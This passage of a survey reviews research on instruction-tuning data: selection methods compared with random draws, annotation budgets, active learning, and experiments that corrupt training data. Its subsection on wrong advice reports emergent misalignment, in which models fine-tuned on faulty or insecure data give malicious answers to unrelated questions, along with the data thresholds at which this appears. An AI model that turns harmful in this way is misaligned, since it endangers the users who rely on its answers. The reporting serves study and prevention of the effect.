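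*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that IFD picked examples with very short instructions, averaging 42 tokens on one dataset. Selecting examples with high cross-entropy (the total loss on the text) favoured long responses instead. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that IFD chose a disproportionate amount of ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Compared with a model trained on a random set balanced across sources, the resulting model did better on AlpacaEval, where a judge model rates chat responses (57.4 against 43.2), but much worse on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test (17.0 against 87.9).

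### The challenge from random draws

A filtered set is smaller than its pool, and its examples were selected. Comparing it with a random sample of the same size isolates the effect of the selection. Several random samples are better than one, because a single sample may be unusually good or bad.

Xia and colleagues made this comparison on two large pools, OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million examples, and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats with ChatGPT. They chose 10,000 examples with each of six selection methods and compared the results with five random draws. Four of the methods, including IFD and cross-entropy, were meant to select for quality and two for diversity. The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

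| Pool and model | Five random draws | Six selection methods | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 57.0–59.3 | 54.0–59.6 | 59.7 |
| OpenHermes, Llama3-8B | 51.6–54.0 | 47.6–53.5 | 57.2 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 58.5–59.6 | 53.8–60.5 | 61.7 |
| WildChat, Llama3-8B | 52.8–54.4 | 51.2–54.6 | 54.6 |

No method reliably beat random selection, and several did worse than the worst random draw. The strongest evidence for selection comes from ZIP, which avoids repetition by picking examples that compress poorly. On WildChat it beat all five random draws with both models, by 0.2 and 0.9 points. On OpenHermes it was no better than random.

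Xia and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random selection, with no p-value below 0.30. However, their test would probably miss an improvement of a point or two, because it compares scores across benchmarks, and those scores range from about 30% to more than 80%.

They conclude that diversity matters more than quality in large, mixed pools. To test this, they sorted OpenHermes into clusters of similar examples and took the highest-scoring ones from each cluster. This raised the cross-entropy method's score by 3.2 points on Qwen and 4.9 on Llama, enough to match random draws. The other three quality methods' scores changed less, and some fell slightly. A random draw has roughly the same mix of subjects as its pool, which may be why it is hard to beat.

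Xia and colleagues left out filters like AlpaGasus that use a separate judge model, because they judged that scoring so much data would cost too much. They also had to simplify some methods to run them on pools this large. Their results are therefore evidence against automatic scores computed by the model itself, but weaker evidence about judge models.

### Rankings that change with the test

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) did include judge-model scores. They selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from each of four pools, including Alpaca and Dolly, to train LLaMA-7B. They compared the AlpaGasus filter, IFD, selecting the longest responses, and DEITA. DEITA trains a small model to score examples, then adds them one by one, skipping any too similar to those already chosen.

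On AlpacaEval, only DEITA consistently beat random selection, and its lead narrowed as the selection grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. IFD was the best method for choosing 5,000 examples from Dolly but the worst for choosing 10,000, so a team that picked its method in a trial at the smaller size would have picked the wrong one for the larger size.

The choice of benchmark mattered as much. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive on a broader set of tasks. AlpacaEval scores barely correlated with scores on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit requirements such as a word count. At the largest size, the correlation was close to negative. Training on the full pool was better than training on any selection for LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the response that follows an instruction.

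Even so, the methods can apparently identify some useful examples. When Diddee and Ippolito drew random sets from only the examples that no method had chosen, those sets usually did worse than everything else. An ordinary random draw includes enough of the useful examples to do nearly as well as the methods' selections.

Diddee and Ippolito also estimated what selection costs in computing and model fees:

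| Pool | Judge-model scores | IFD | DEITA | Training on the full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (15,000) | $3.70 | $32 | $10 | $5.20 |
| FLAN sample (88,000) | $21 | $188 | $57 | $29 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | $13 | $111 | $34 | $16 |
| Evol-Instruct (200,000) | $50 | $427 | $130 | $216 |

IFD always cost more than training on the whole pool, and DEITA cost more on three of the four pools. Judge-model scores cost less than full training, but a team that uses them must also pay to train on the examples it keeps. For Alpaca, scoring the pool and then training on 9,229 examples would cost about $15.40, compared with $15.60 for training on all of it. At these prices, saving compute is a poor reason to filter a small pool. The figures also suggest that a judge model could score a million examples for about $250, so cost need not rule out such filters on large pools.

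### A method that beats random draws

Ivison and colleagues used two much larger pools, of 5.8 million and 4.8 million examples. These held all the data that the developers of Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, two open instruction-tuned models, had considered before cutting it down. Here too, most of the methods tested did worse than random selection, and several got worse as the pool grew. For example, when IFD picked 10,000 examples for a single task, its average score fell from 38.7 with a pool of 200,000 to 35.8 with all 5.8 million.

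The exception was a simple method, RDS+, which looks for pool examples similar to a few samples of the task the model will have to do. It works as follows:

1. Collect query examples, with prompts and responses, that represent what the model should be good at. Ivison and colleagues used between 8 and 500 per task.
2. Run a pretrained language model over every query and every pool example. For each token, save the activations of the model's last layer, which form a long list of numbers.
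3. Average these lists over the text, giving token i a weight of i/(1 + 2 + … + L), where L is the number of tokens. In a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens count for more because their activations reflect more of the text.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between each query and each pool example. It is 1 if the two averages point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.
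5. For each task, score every pool example by its similarity to the closest query for that task.
6. Let the tasks take turns choosing their highest-scoring example, dropping duplicates, until the training set is full.

Taking turns matters because raw similarities are higher for some tasks than for others. School mathematics queries matched the pool more closely than chat queries did, so ranking by average similarity would have filled the set with mathematics. In the test, averaging scored 47.9 and taking turns scored 50.9.

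The table shows average scores on seven tests. The two columns use different base models (Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Training set | Tülu 2 pool, 326,000 chosen | Tülu 3 pool, 939,000 chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 74.6 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| The developers' own mixture | 49.5 | 73.3 |
| RDS+, queries from the tested tasks | 50.9 | 76.1 |
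| RDS+, queries from Arena Hard | 50.4 | 67.3 |

RDS+ also matched the score from training on all 5.8 million Tülu 2 examples while using about 6% of them. On the same pool, drawing equal numbers of examples from each source scored three points higher than drawing at random, with no extra compute.

RDS+ has to score the whole pool before training starts. Ivison and colleagues estimate that scoring an example takes a third as much computation as training on it, so scoring 5.8 million examples takes as much as training on 1.9 million. With the computation needed to select 326,000 examples using RDS+ and train on them, a team could instead train on 2.3 million random examples. RDS+ starts to be worth the extra computation at about this selection size. For larger selections, it beat random selection by about two points on average while using less computation. For a selection of 10,000, nearly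 all the computation would go to scoring. A smaller model can do the scoring almost as well. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model chose the data, the trained models averaged 61.9, compared with 63.0 for the best selector.

This result is compatible with the failures that Xia and colleagues found. The methods they tested looked for examples that were good in general, while RDS+ used samples from the benchmarks on which the final models were evaluated, information that random selection did not have. When the queries came from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, RDS+ still did well on the Tülu 2 pool but scored seven points below random selection on the Tülu 3 pool. Selecting by similarity is therefore useful to a team that can describe what its model is for, but using the wrong queries can be worse than selecting at random.

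RDS+ also works best when the responses already exist. When it used only the prompts, its score in the single-task test dropped from 46.4 to 43.2, only a point above balanced random selection. This makes it less useful for deciding which responses to pay for.

### Training settings that reverse the result

All of these studies judge a dataset by the model it produces, so the result also depends on how the researchers train the model. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025) show in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* that this effect can be large. They trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and on Alpaca-Longest, the 1,000 longest examples in Alpaca. For each dataset, they used all 16 combinations of two values each for the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of passes through the data.

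Alpaca-Longest was clearly better with at least five of the combinations of settings, and LIMA with at least two, so either set could look like the higher-quality one. In some cases, the settings mattered more than the data. On one set of 180 test prompts, a model trained on LIMA with one combination won 146 comparisons against a model trained on the same examples with another.

A small filtered set could look bad only because the model was trained for too few passes. With batches of 128, three passes over 1,000 examples give a model only about 24 updates. Of ten earlier studies that trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, seven used three passes, whereas the best settings that Moon and colleagues tried used 15. Comparing the small set with a larger pool at the same number of passes would not reveal that the model had too little training.

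Moon and colleagues recommend comparing datasets only after finding good settings for each. By that standard, they consider Alpaca-Longest arguably better than LIMA. This weakens the case for careful curation, since researchers wrote or selected every LIMA example, while making Alpaca-Longest requires only sorting a machine-written set by length.

### Length compared with quality scores

Xia and colleagues also found length useful. They grouped each pool into clusters and chose examples from each cluster by their number of tokens. With Llama3-8B, this method scored 56.2 using the OpenHermes pool and 55.5 using WildChat, better than every random draw and all six other methods. With Qwen2-7B, it was no better than random selection. They suggest that weaker base models benefit most from long texts.

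Longer examples give a model more text to learn from, so a fair test has to hold the amount of text constant. Necula and colleagues did this and found that the ratio of response length to prompt length was a more reliable criterion for filtering than total length, similarity in meaning or the rarity of words in the response.

To check whether similarity in meaning had a separate effect, they removed the examples with the highest length ratios and sorted the rest by similarity again. On the FLAN dataset, the middle group then lost its unexpected advantage. Removing the examples with the highest similarity left the results for the length ratio almost unchanged. The length ratio therefore explains much of the apparent benefit of similarity, but not the reverse.

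The ratio mostly separates tasks that ask the model to write a text from tasks that supply a text and ask a question about it. A typical example with a high ratio asks for a positive restaurant review, while one with a low ratio supplies a review and asks whether it is positive. In FLAN, examples with high ratios had a median prompt of 44 tokens and a median response of 24.5. For the rest, the medians were 113.5 and 3. Since the loss counts only response tokens, a model learns from about a third of the text in a typical high-ratio example and from under 3% in a typical low-ratio one. The score measures this share and doesn't depend on whether the response is true.

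The main evidence for the ratio is also perplexity, which Zhou and colleagues found could be misleading. As they trained LIMA for longer, its perplexity on held-out answers got worse, but ChatGPT gave the model's own answers higher ratings. They chose the final version by hand.

Equal numbers of tokens don't mean equal annotation costs, either. The median length is about 69 tokens for FLAN examples with a high ratio and about 117 for the others, so the same number of tokens contains roughly 1.7 times as many high-ratio examples. Those examples also have longer responses, so the better, high-ratio group would cost considerably more if people had to produce both.

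### What it costs to discard examples

Under a compute budget, a filtered set should be compared with a random sample of the same size, because training on either takes the same compute. Under an annotation budget, the filtered set has to beat the full pool, which is already paid for. Few results are strong by that standard. In Xia and colleagues' main comparison, none of the six methods beat the full pool by any meaningful amount. Chen and colleagues reported an improvement over the full pool, mainly in judged answers to open-ended prompts. Diddee and Ippolito found that selected and random sets both often beat the full pool, but they did not adjust the training settings for the full pool, which may have lowered its scores.

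Filtering is cheap when the examples cost almost nothing to produce. If a model writes drafts for $0.01 each and a judge model scores them for about $0.00025 each, keeping 18% of them costs about six cents per kept example. A team could afford to filter even more strictly and generate more drafts to replace the discarded ones. Web data is similar, apart from the cost of collecting and cleaning it.

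By contrast, a human-written set the size of Dolly would cost $15,000 at $1.00 per example. Keeping only the 2,996 examples that passed Chen and colleagues' threshold raises the cost of each to about $5.00 and discards $12,000 worth of writing. By Diddee and Ippolito's estimates, the smaller set would save about $4.20 in training, but scoring the pool would cost $3.70, leaving a net saving of about 50 cents. Filtering therefore makes sense only if the model improves without the discarded examples. Chen and colleagues found that it did, again with GPT-4 as the main judge.

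A team that has already bought the examples can cheaply train one model on the full set and another on the filtered set, then use whichever does better on the team's task. A team that has not yet hired anyone could instead pay $5.00 each for 3,000 carefully written examples. None of these experiments compares that plan with hiring cheaper writers for 15,000 examples and filtering strictly.

If the team chooses the cheaper writers, at $1.00 per example, the cost of each kept example depends heavily on how strict the filter is. With the scores that ChatGPT gave Alpaca, a threshold of 4.0 would raise that cost to $1.33, and a threshold of 4.5 would raise it to $5.63. The stricter threshold would be worth planning for only if it made each kept example more than four times as valuable. Scoring costs $0.25 per thousand examples, so the team can score each day's work and ask a person to look at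 the lowest-scoring examples before paying for thousands more like them.

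## Experiments on choosing which prompts to annotate and when to stop

A team can save annotation money by choosing its prompts first and paying only for the responses it plans to use, whereas filtering finished examples saves nothing because the team has already paid for them. If a team has 15,000 unanswered prompts and each response costs $1.00, annotating only 3,000 of the prompts costs $3,000 instead of $15,000. In *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*, Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025) call this approach label-efficient learning. It suits teams that already have plenty of prompts, for example from their customers.

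The drawback is that IFD and many other selection scores need the response, which hasn't been written yet. A model can guess the missing responses, but scores based on guesses can mislead. Qin and colleagues, who developed Hidden Cartographer, tested this with four selection methods on a pool of 80,852 medical questions, training Llama-2-7B on 15% of the pool each time. When the methods used the correct answers, the trained models averaged between 49.2% and 50.3% on medical tests. When they used only guesses, the averages fell to between 34.0% and 48.0%, all below the 48.6% average for random selection.

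### Choosing every prompt in one step

In *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2024) chose prompts from a pool of 99,000 FLAN prompts before looking at any responses. They used the pretrained Llama-2-7B to choose in one of two ways. Uncertainty methods have the model answer each prompt and pick the prompts where its word predictions are least certain. Diversity methods compare the model's internal activations on the prompts and pick a set that covers the pool. One diversity method, facility location, uses the same formula as *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, but compares only the prompts.

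Most uncertainty methods did no better than random selection. Bhatt and colleagues attribute this to such methods often picking near-duplicates. Facility location did better, and 45,000 prompts chosen this way gave about the same MMLU score as 90,000 random ones. If that held generally, a team could buy half as many responses.

Arabelly and colleagues repeated the test on a similar pool of 90,000 prompts, and facility location no longer clearly beat random selection on MMLU. A simpler method did. It gives every task in the pool at least five examples and divides the rest of the budget so that the number of examples for task t is

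n_t = C / conf_t, up to the number of prompts available.

Here conf_t is the model's average confidence on task t, and C is a constant that makes the example counts add up to the budget. The model's confidence in one answer is the product of its token probabilities. If average confidence is 0.4 on translation and 0.1 on open questions, open questions get four times as many examples. Within each task, the method picks prompts at random.

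The table gives MMLU scores from both studies. The test conditions differed, so scores are comparable only within a study.

| Examples annotated | Bhatt: random | Bhatt: facility location | Arabelly: random | Arabelly: facility location | Arabelly: split by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 44.3 | 45.1 | 45.7 | 44.7 | 47.9 |
| 30,000 | 44.9 | 47.1 | 46.3 | 46.9 | 48.3 |
| 45,000 | 46.0 | 47.6 | 47.9 | 47.7 | 48.5 |
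| 90,000 | 47.8 | – | 48.9 | – | – |

Training on 20,000 examples chosen using the split by task worked as well as training on 45,000 random ones. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, no method was consistently best. On Dolly, training on 3,000 examples chosen using the split gave an MMLU score of 39.7, compared with 33.3 for 3,000 random examples and 35.3 for all 13,500. Arabelly and colleagues describe this as saving up to 80% of annotation costs.

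The 80% saving is measured in examples rather than money. The method probably favours tasks with long answers, because a product of probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer. On Dolly, most of the budget went to open questions, brainstorming and general questions, while classification got few examples. A brainstorming answer takes longer to write than a category name, so the saving in wages would probably be smaller.

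### Hidden Cartographer

Qin and colleagues choose prompts in rounds, so that the first annotations guide the later choices. Their October 2026 method works as follows:

1. Experts answer a random 5% of the prompts.
2. Fine-tune the target model on the answered prompts for five passes and save a copy after each. For each example, calculate the average probability per token that each copy gives to the expert's answer. The mean of the five values is the confidence C, and their standard deviation is the variability V.
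3. Train a small network to predict C and V from the original model's hidden state, meaning its internal activations, at the last token of the prompt.
4. Score every unanswered prompt with these predictions, and send the top-scoring prompts, equal to 5% of the pool, to the experts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the annotation budget runs out.
6. Recalculate C and V for all the annotated examples from the experts' answers, and train the final model on the half with the highest scores.

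With C and V rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the pool, the score is

0.5·C + 0.5·V − 0.2·(|C − median C| + |V − median V|).

Suppose the five copies give an expert's answer probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Before rescaling, C is 0.54 and V is 0.22. An answer that stays at 0.95 has a higher C, but its V is zero because the model had already learned it. The score favours answers that the model can learn but hasn't yet learned, and the last term penalises extreme cases.

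The experiments used pools of 80,852 medical, 41,032 financial and 11,204 legal examples. They used existing answers in place of expert annotations, and most of these answers were short, such as an exam option or a category. The annotation budget was 30% of the pool in medicine and finance and 20% in law. In medicine, that meant about 24,300 answers, of which the final model trained on about 12,100.

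Hidden Cartographer had the highest average accuracy in all three domains, ahead of random selection and 12 other selection methods. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Domain | Random selection | Random annotation, then pruning | Hidden Cartographer | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 48.6% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 53.1% |
| Finance | 74.6% | 75.5% | 77.9% | 58.6% |
| Law | 35.4% | 43.3% | 44.7% | 34.2% |

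The lead over random selection was 2.9 points in medicine, 3.3 in finance and 9.2 in law, but experts answered only half as many prompts for the random baseline. The second column is a fairer comparison for an annotation budget, because experts answered the same number of prompts, chosen at random, and the answers were then pruned in the same way. Compared with that baseline, choosing the prompts added only 0.5, 2.4 and 1.3 points respectively, and Qin and colleagues give no error ranges for these gains. In medicine and law, most of the original lead therefore came from buying twice as many answers and keeping the better half.

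Pruning saved computation but didn't always improve the model. Training on every answer the method bought gave 51.6% in medicine and 78.9% in finance, slightly better than the pruned sets, but only 41.3% in law. The paper doesn't report results for training on all of an equally large random set, the obvious alternative for a team with enough computing power.

The gain also varied with the test and the model. Nearly all of the improvement in law came from one test, classifying legal cases, where accuracy rose from 41.8% to 66.8%. With Qwen2-7B as the base model, the lead over random selection was 0.5 points in medicine, 2.6 in finance and 5.8 in law. Qwen2 scored higher in finance when trained on the full pool than on any selected subset, so Llama 2's low full-pool score there doesn't hold across models.

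### Chosen human labels and cheap model labels

A team can also have a language model label everything instead of choosing which examples to annotate. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared the cost of both options on a classification task, deciding whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. They trained four small classifiers on labels from crowdworkers or from GPT-5.2 and tested them against human labels. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments, where 1 is perfect.

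| Training labels | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human, actively chosen | $44 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
| 530 human, random | $44 | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

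The actively chosen set began with 30 comments and grew by 50 in each of ten rounds. For the results in the table, each round added the comments that the current classifier was least sure about. This gave slightly higher scores than random choice, but none of the four selection methods had a reliable advantage. One likely reason is that a language model had already narrowed 278,000 comments to the 26,000 about immigration, leaving few irrelevant comments to avoid.

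Three of the four classifiers performed better when trained on the $28 set of model labels than on the $316 set of human labels. The $316 figure is probably an overestimate, because Hakimi and colleagues divided the study's total cost evenly among 5,000 comments, although the 1,200 comments reserved for evaluation each had three or six labels. Dividing the total by the roughly 8,150 individual labels instead gives about $194 for the 3,800 training labels, which is still about seven times the cost of the model labels.

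The result depends on GPT-5.2 being able to do the task about as well as a crowdworker, and on a prompt that split the judgement into the same two yes/no questions the workers answered. A specialist's written response is much harder to replace, so the study is a better guide to buying simple labels than to buying demonstrations. The team still needed people to label the evaluation set.

### Predicting how many examples to buy

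The methods above assume the team has already decided how many examples to buy. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks and found that some needed a few dozen examples to reach human-level accuracy while others needed thousands. Accuracy before fine-tuning poorly predicted how many examples a task would need.

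The method uses 32 labelled examples to estimate how many will be enough. It runs the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled items and finds the 10% on which the model is least confident. People then label 32 of those. For each labelled example, the method calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which training on that example would change the model. The median cosine similarity between pairs of gradients, d, measures how similar these directions are. A high d suggests that a few examples will be enough.

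A line fitted to the results on other tasks converts d into a predicted area under the learning curve:

A = 0.545·d + 0.310.

The predicted curve is then

f(n) = n^p, where p = (1 − A)/A.

Both axes run from 0 to 1. On the vertical axis, 0 is accuracy before fine-tuning and 1 is the best accuracy the model can reach, usually taken to be human level. The horizontal axis is the number of examples, up to 5,000, on a logarithmic scale.

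If d is 0.2, A is about 0.42 and p is about 1.39. With the scale starting at one example, the curve predicts that about 1,400 examples will achieve 80% of the possible improvement and about 3,700 will achieve 95%. The average error in A was 0.086, which would change the 1,400 estimate to about 900 or 2,000, so the method gives only a rough figure for planning.

Je and Raffel compared it with two simpler plans. One is to annotate in rounds, retraining the model after 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 examples and stopping once it is good enough. The other is to annotate all 5,000 at once. The table shows the average waste under each plan.

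| Target, as a share of the best accuracy | Rounds: extra training runs | All 5,000: extra annotations | Prediction: extra annotations | Prediction: extra training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 3,860 | 219 | 1 |
| 80% | 4 | 3,209 | 748 | 1 |
| 90% | 5 | 2,602 | 701 | 1 |
| 95% | 5 | 1,699 | 1,115 | 1 |

Which plan is cheapest depends on the price of an annotation relative to a training run. At the 90% target, prediction saves four training runs compared with rounds but buys 701 more annotations than necessary, so it is cheaper only if a run, including staff time, costs more than about 175 annotations. That threshold is $175 when an annotation costs $1 and $17,500 when a specialist charges $100, so rounds make more sense for expensive experts. The comparison also understates the cost of rounds, because it assumes that the number of examples needed is always one of the seven steps.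 In practice, a team whose task needs 1,100 examples would buy 2,500.

The fitted line is specific to one model. Mistral and Qwen models needed different coefficients, and finding them requires fine-tuning each new model on many tasks. The prediction also becomes less accurate when a model doesn't reach human level within 5,000 examples. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, the model's accuracy was still below 75% of human level after 10,000 examples. The main tests were classification and question answering, and Je and Raffel leave a fuller treatment of written responses to future work.

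### The costs of working in rounds

Choosing prompts in rounds can improve the selection as well as show when to stop. In *Interactive Multi-fidelity Learning for Cost-effective Adaptation of Language Model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), people labelled the 200 items on which a model's predictions were least certain, and GPT-3.5 labelled another 800. Spreading this work over five rounds instead of one raised scores by four to six points on four financial and medical tasks. For Hidden Cartographer, most of the benefit came early. One round found 62% of the examples that the method's own score ranked highest, five rounds found 68% and 100 rounds found 69%.

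Each round also adds training and waiting time. On the medical pool, Hidden Cartographer needs about 4,000 expert answers per round, then five passes of fine-tuning before the experts can continue. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 language-processing practitioners and examined 33 projects in which people had annotated in rounds. Waits between rounds ranged from under a minute to a week, and more than half of the respondents would accept a day. Annotation stopped when the money ran out in 39% of projects and on the basis of a test on held-out data in 30%. Most said they would work this way again, though some complained about the setup effort and doubted that it had saved labour. The survey recruited partly from people who had published on the method, so its respondents may view it more favourably than most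 practitioners do.

The chosen examples may also suit only the model that helped to choose them. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) reports that a different model trained on such a set often did worse than when trained on a random set of the same size. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) finds that reuse is generally reasonable with newer language models but still fails in some cases on most datasets. The risk matters because datasets often outlive the models they were made for, as *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) points out. A team that expects to change models soon could split its budget by task and pick prompts at random within each task, which ties the data less closely to one model.

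## Experiments that add errors to the training data on purpose

Researchers take a dataset they trust, replace a known share of its examples with faulty versions, and train the same model on the original and altered sets. The number of examples stays the same, so any difference in the results comes from the replacements. Filtering studies can't show how much harm a faulty example does, because a filter changes the size and make-up of the training set along with its error rate.

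Replacing 400 of 2,000 good responses with flawed ones leaves only 1,600 good examples, and a model might do worse with fewer good examples even if the 400 flawed ones had no effect. Separating the two effects requires training another model on the 1,600 good examples alone.

### Sloppy responses

In *Instruct-SkillMix*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write instructions and responses that each combined two skills, such as critical thinking and system design. GPT-4-Turbo listed the skills itself for one dataset and extracted them from existing data for the other. The researchers replaced 20% of the responses in each set of 2,000 examples with either one-paragraph answers or long but deliberately unhelpful ones. The table gives Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

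| Training set | Skills listed by GPT-4-Turbo | Skills from existing data |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 good | 36.2% | 31.6% |
| 1,000 good | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| 1,600 good, 400 short | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| 1,600 good, 400 sloppy | 24.6% | 0.8% |

If a model learned to give a sloppy answer a fifth of the time and always lost with it, its win rate would fall by a fifth, to about 29% on the first dataset and 25% on the second. Both models did worse. Having fewer good examples can't explain the drop, because 1,000 good examples alone did better than either sloppy mixture. The short responses also had a disproportionate effect, cutting the average length of the model's answers on the second dataset from 2,817 characters to 1,746.

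Kaur and colleagues compare the poor responses to the work of "shirkers" and suggest that such contributors help explain why naive crowdsourcing has rarely produced good instruction data. If so, screening writers would be worth paying for. However, a language model wrote all the poor responses, and careless people probably fail in more varied ways. The near-total collapse also happened on only one of two similar datasets, so 20% poor responses is not a general limit.

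### Wrong advice and its effect on safety

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples from coding, finance, health or law, with 10% to 90% of the responses wrong. A judge model then graded answers to 100 new questions in the same field. The table gives the share of answers the judge rated poor or dangerous when the training errors were obvious.

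| Wrong training examples | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 75% | 29% | 57% | 55% | 41% |
| 90% | 49% | 84% | 75% | 90% |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that even 10% errors cause a dramatic drop in performance and safety, but these figures show almost no damage below 50%. In finance, for example, the share of answers rated excellent fell from 89% before fine-tuning to 16% with 10% errors, but it was still 17% with 50% errors, so fine-tuning itself probably caused the drop. They did not test this by fine-tuning a model on fully correct data.

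They also tested for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad material, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious or harmful answers to unrelated questions. In coding, finance and law, the rate of harmful answers stayed at 0% as long as at least half of the training examples were correct. When 90% of the examples were wrong, the rate was between 23% and 47% in finance and law but still 0% in coding.

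In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI also used 6,000 examples and found a lower threshold for health advice. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the advice was subtly wrong, but for code it took 75% insecure examples. A pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters grew stronger when only 5% of the examples contained errors, before the model's answers changed. A dataset can therefore pass an accuracy test and still affect the model internally.

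Emergent misalignment doesn't always occur, and developers can often prevent or reverse it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually avoided it. The OpenAI team removed most of it by training on a few hundred correct examples. They recommend prioritizing checks on the data used near the end of training, which is useful advice for a team that can't review everything.

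### Garbled instructions

Faults in the wording of instructions do much less harm. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) combined three datasets into about 123,000 examples and garbled some or all of the instructions. They deleted, shuffled, replaced or inserted words, or added misspellings, but left the responses intact. For example, shuffling might turn "Summarize the following paragraph" into "following the Summarize paragraph". The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, with the test's instructions left unaltered.

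| Model | Not fine-tuned | No instructions garbled | 50% garbled | 75% garbled | 100% garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 79.9% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 56.3% | 58.4% | 58.2% | 57.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 88.8% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 80.2% | 82.3% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 82.0% |

Garbling every instruction lowered scores by at most 0.6 points, and it slightly raised the larger Qwen model's score. In a separate test on one of the datasets, Llama 8B scored 58.0% after training on instructions with all their words shuffled, compared with 56.0% for intact instructions. That difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

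One likely reason garbled instructions do little harm is that the usual loss counts only response tokens, so training doesn't teach the model to write garbled text. The accompanying text also often makes the task clear. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that garbling instructions may also keep a model from depending on exact wording.

However, GSM8K is a weak test of the harm. Fine-tuning on clean instructions raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.1 points, so bad instructions had little benefit to remove, and the test prompts included eight worked examples. The result also doesn't cover clear instructions paired with answers to different questions, which teach the model to give the wrong response.

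*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares faulty inputs with wrong outputs on the same tasks. The researchers made outputs wrong by flipping sentiment labels or by swapping in an answer or translation from another example. They made inputs faulty by adding typing errors to about 10% of the words, or grammar mistakes at a rate of about 15%. The table gives each task's score on its usual metric, out of 100, with 40% of the training examples corrupted.

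| Task and model | Clean data | Wrong outputs | Typing errors in inputs | Grammar errors in inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Llama-2 7B | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 0.5B | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Questions on a passage, Llama-2 7B | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Questions on a passage, Qwen2 0.5B | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Translation, Llama-2 7B | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |
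| Translation, Qwen2 0.5B | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |

Wrong outputs did more harm in every row. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a swapped answer is completely wrong, while a passage with a few typing errors is still readable. The individual scores are also unreliable. On questions about a passage, Llama-2 scored 52.2 with 30% wrong outputs but 73.9 with 40%. Even so, a project that can check only part of each example should check the response, and whether it answers the instruction, before correcting the instruction's spelling.

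### Responses that are partly right

A response can fail a check and still be mostly sound. In *From Complex to Simple*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2024) studied naturally occurring errors. They had GPT-3.5 correct a weaker model's responses to 1,467 instructions, most with three to five requirements such as length or format. Only 515 of the corrected responses met every requirement. They trained Llama 2 13B on different parts of this data and measured how often each resulting model met every requirement of a new instruction.

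| Training set | All requirements met |
|---|---|
| All 1,467 examples | 46.2% |
| The 515 fully correct examples | 44.6% |
| 515 examples drawn at random | 39.0% |

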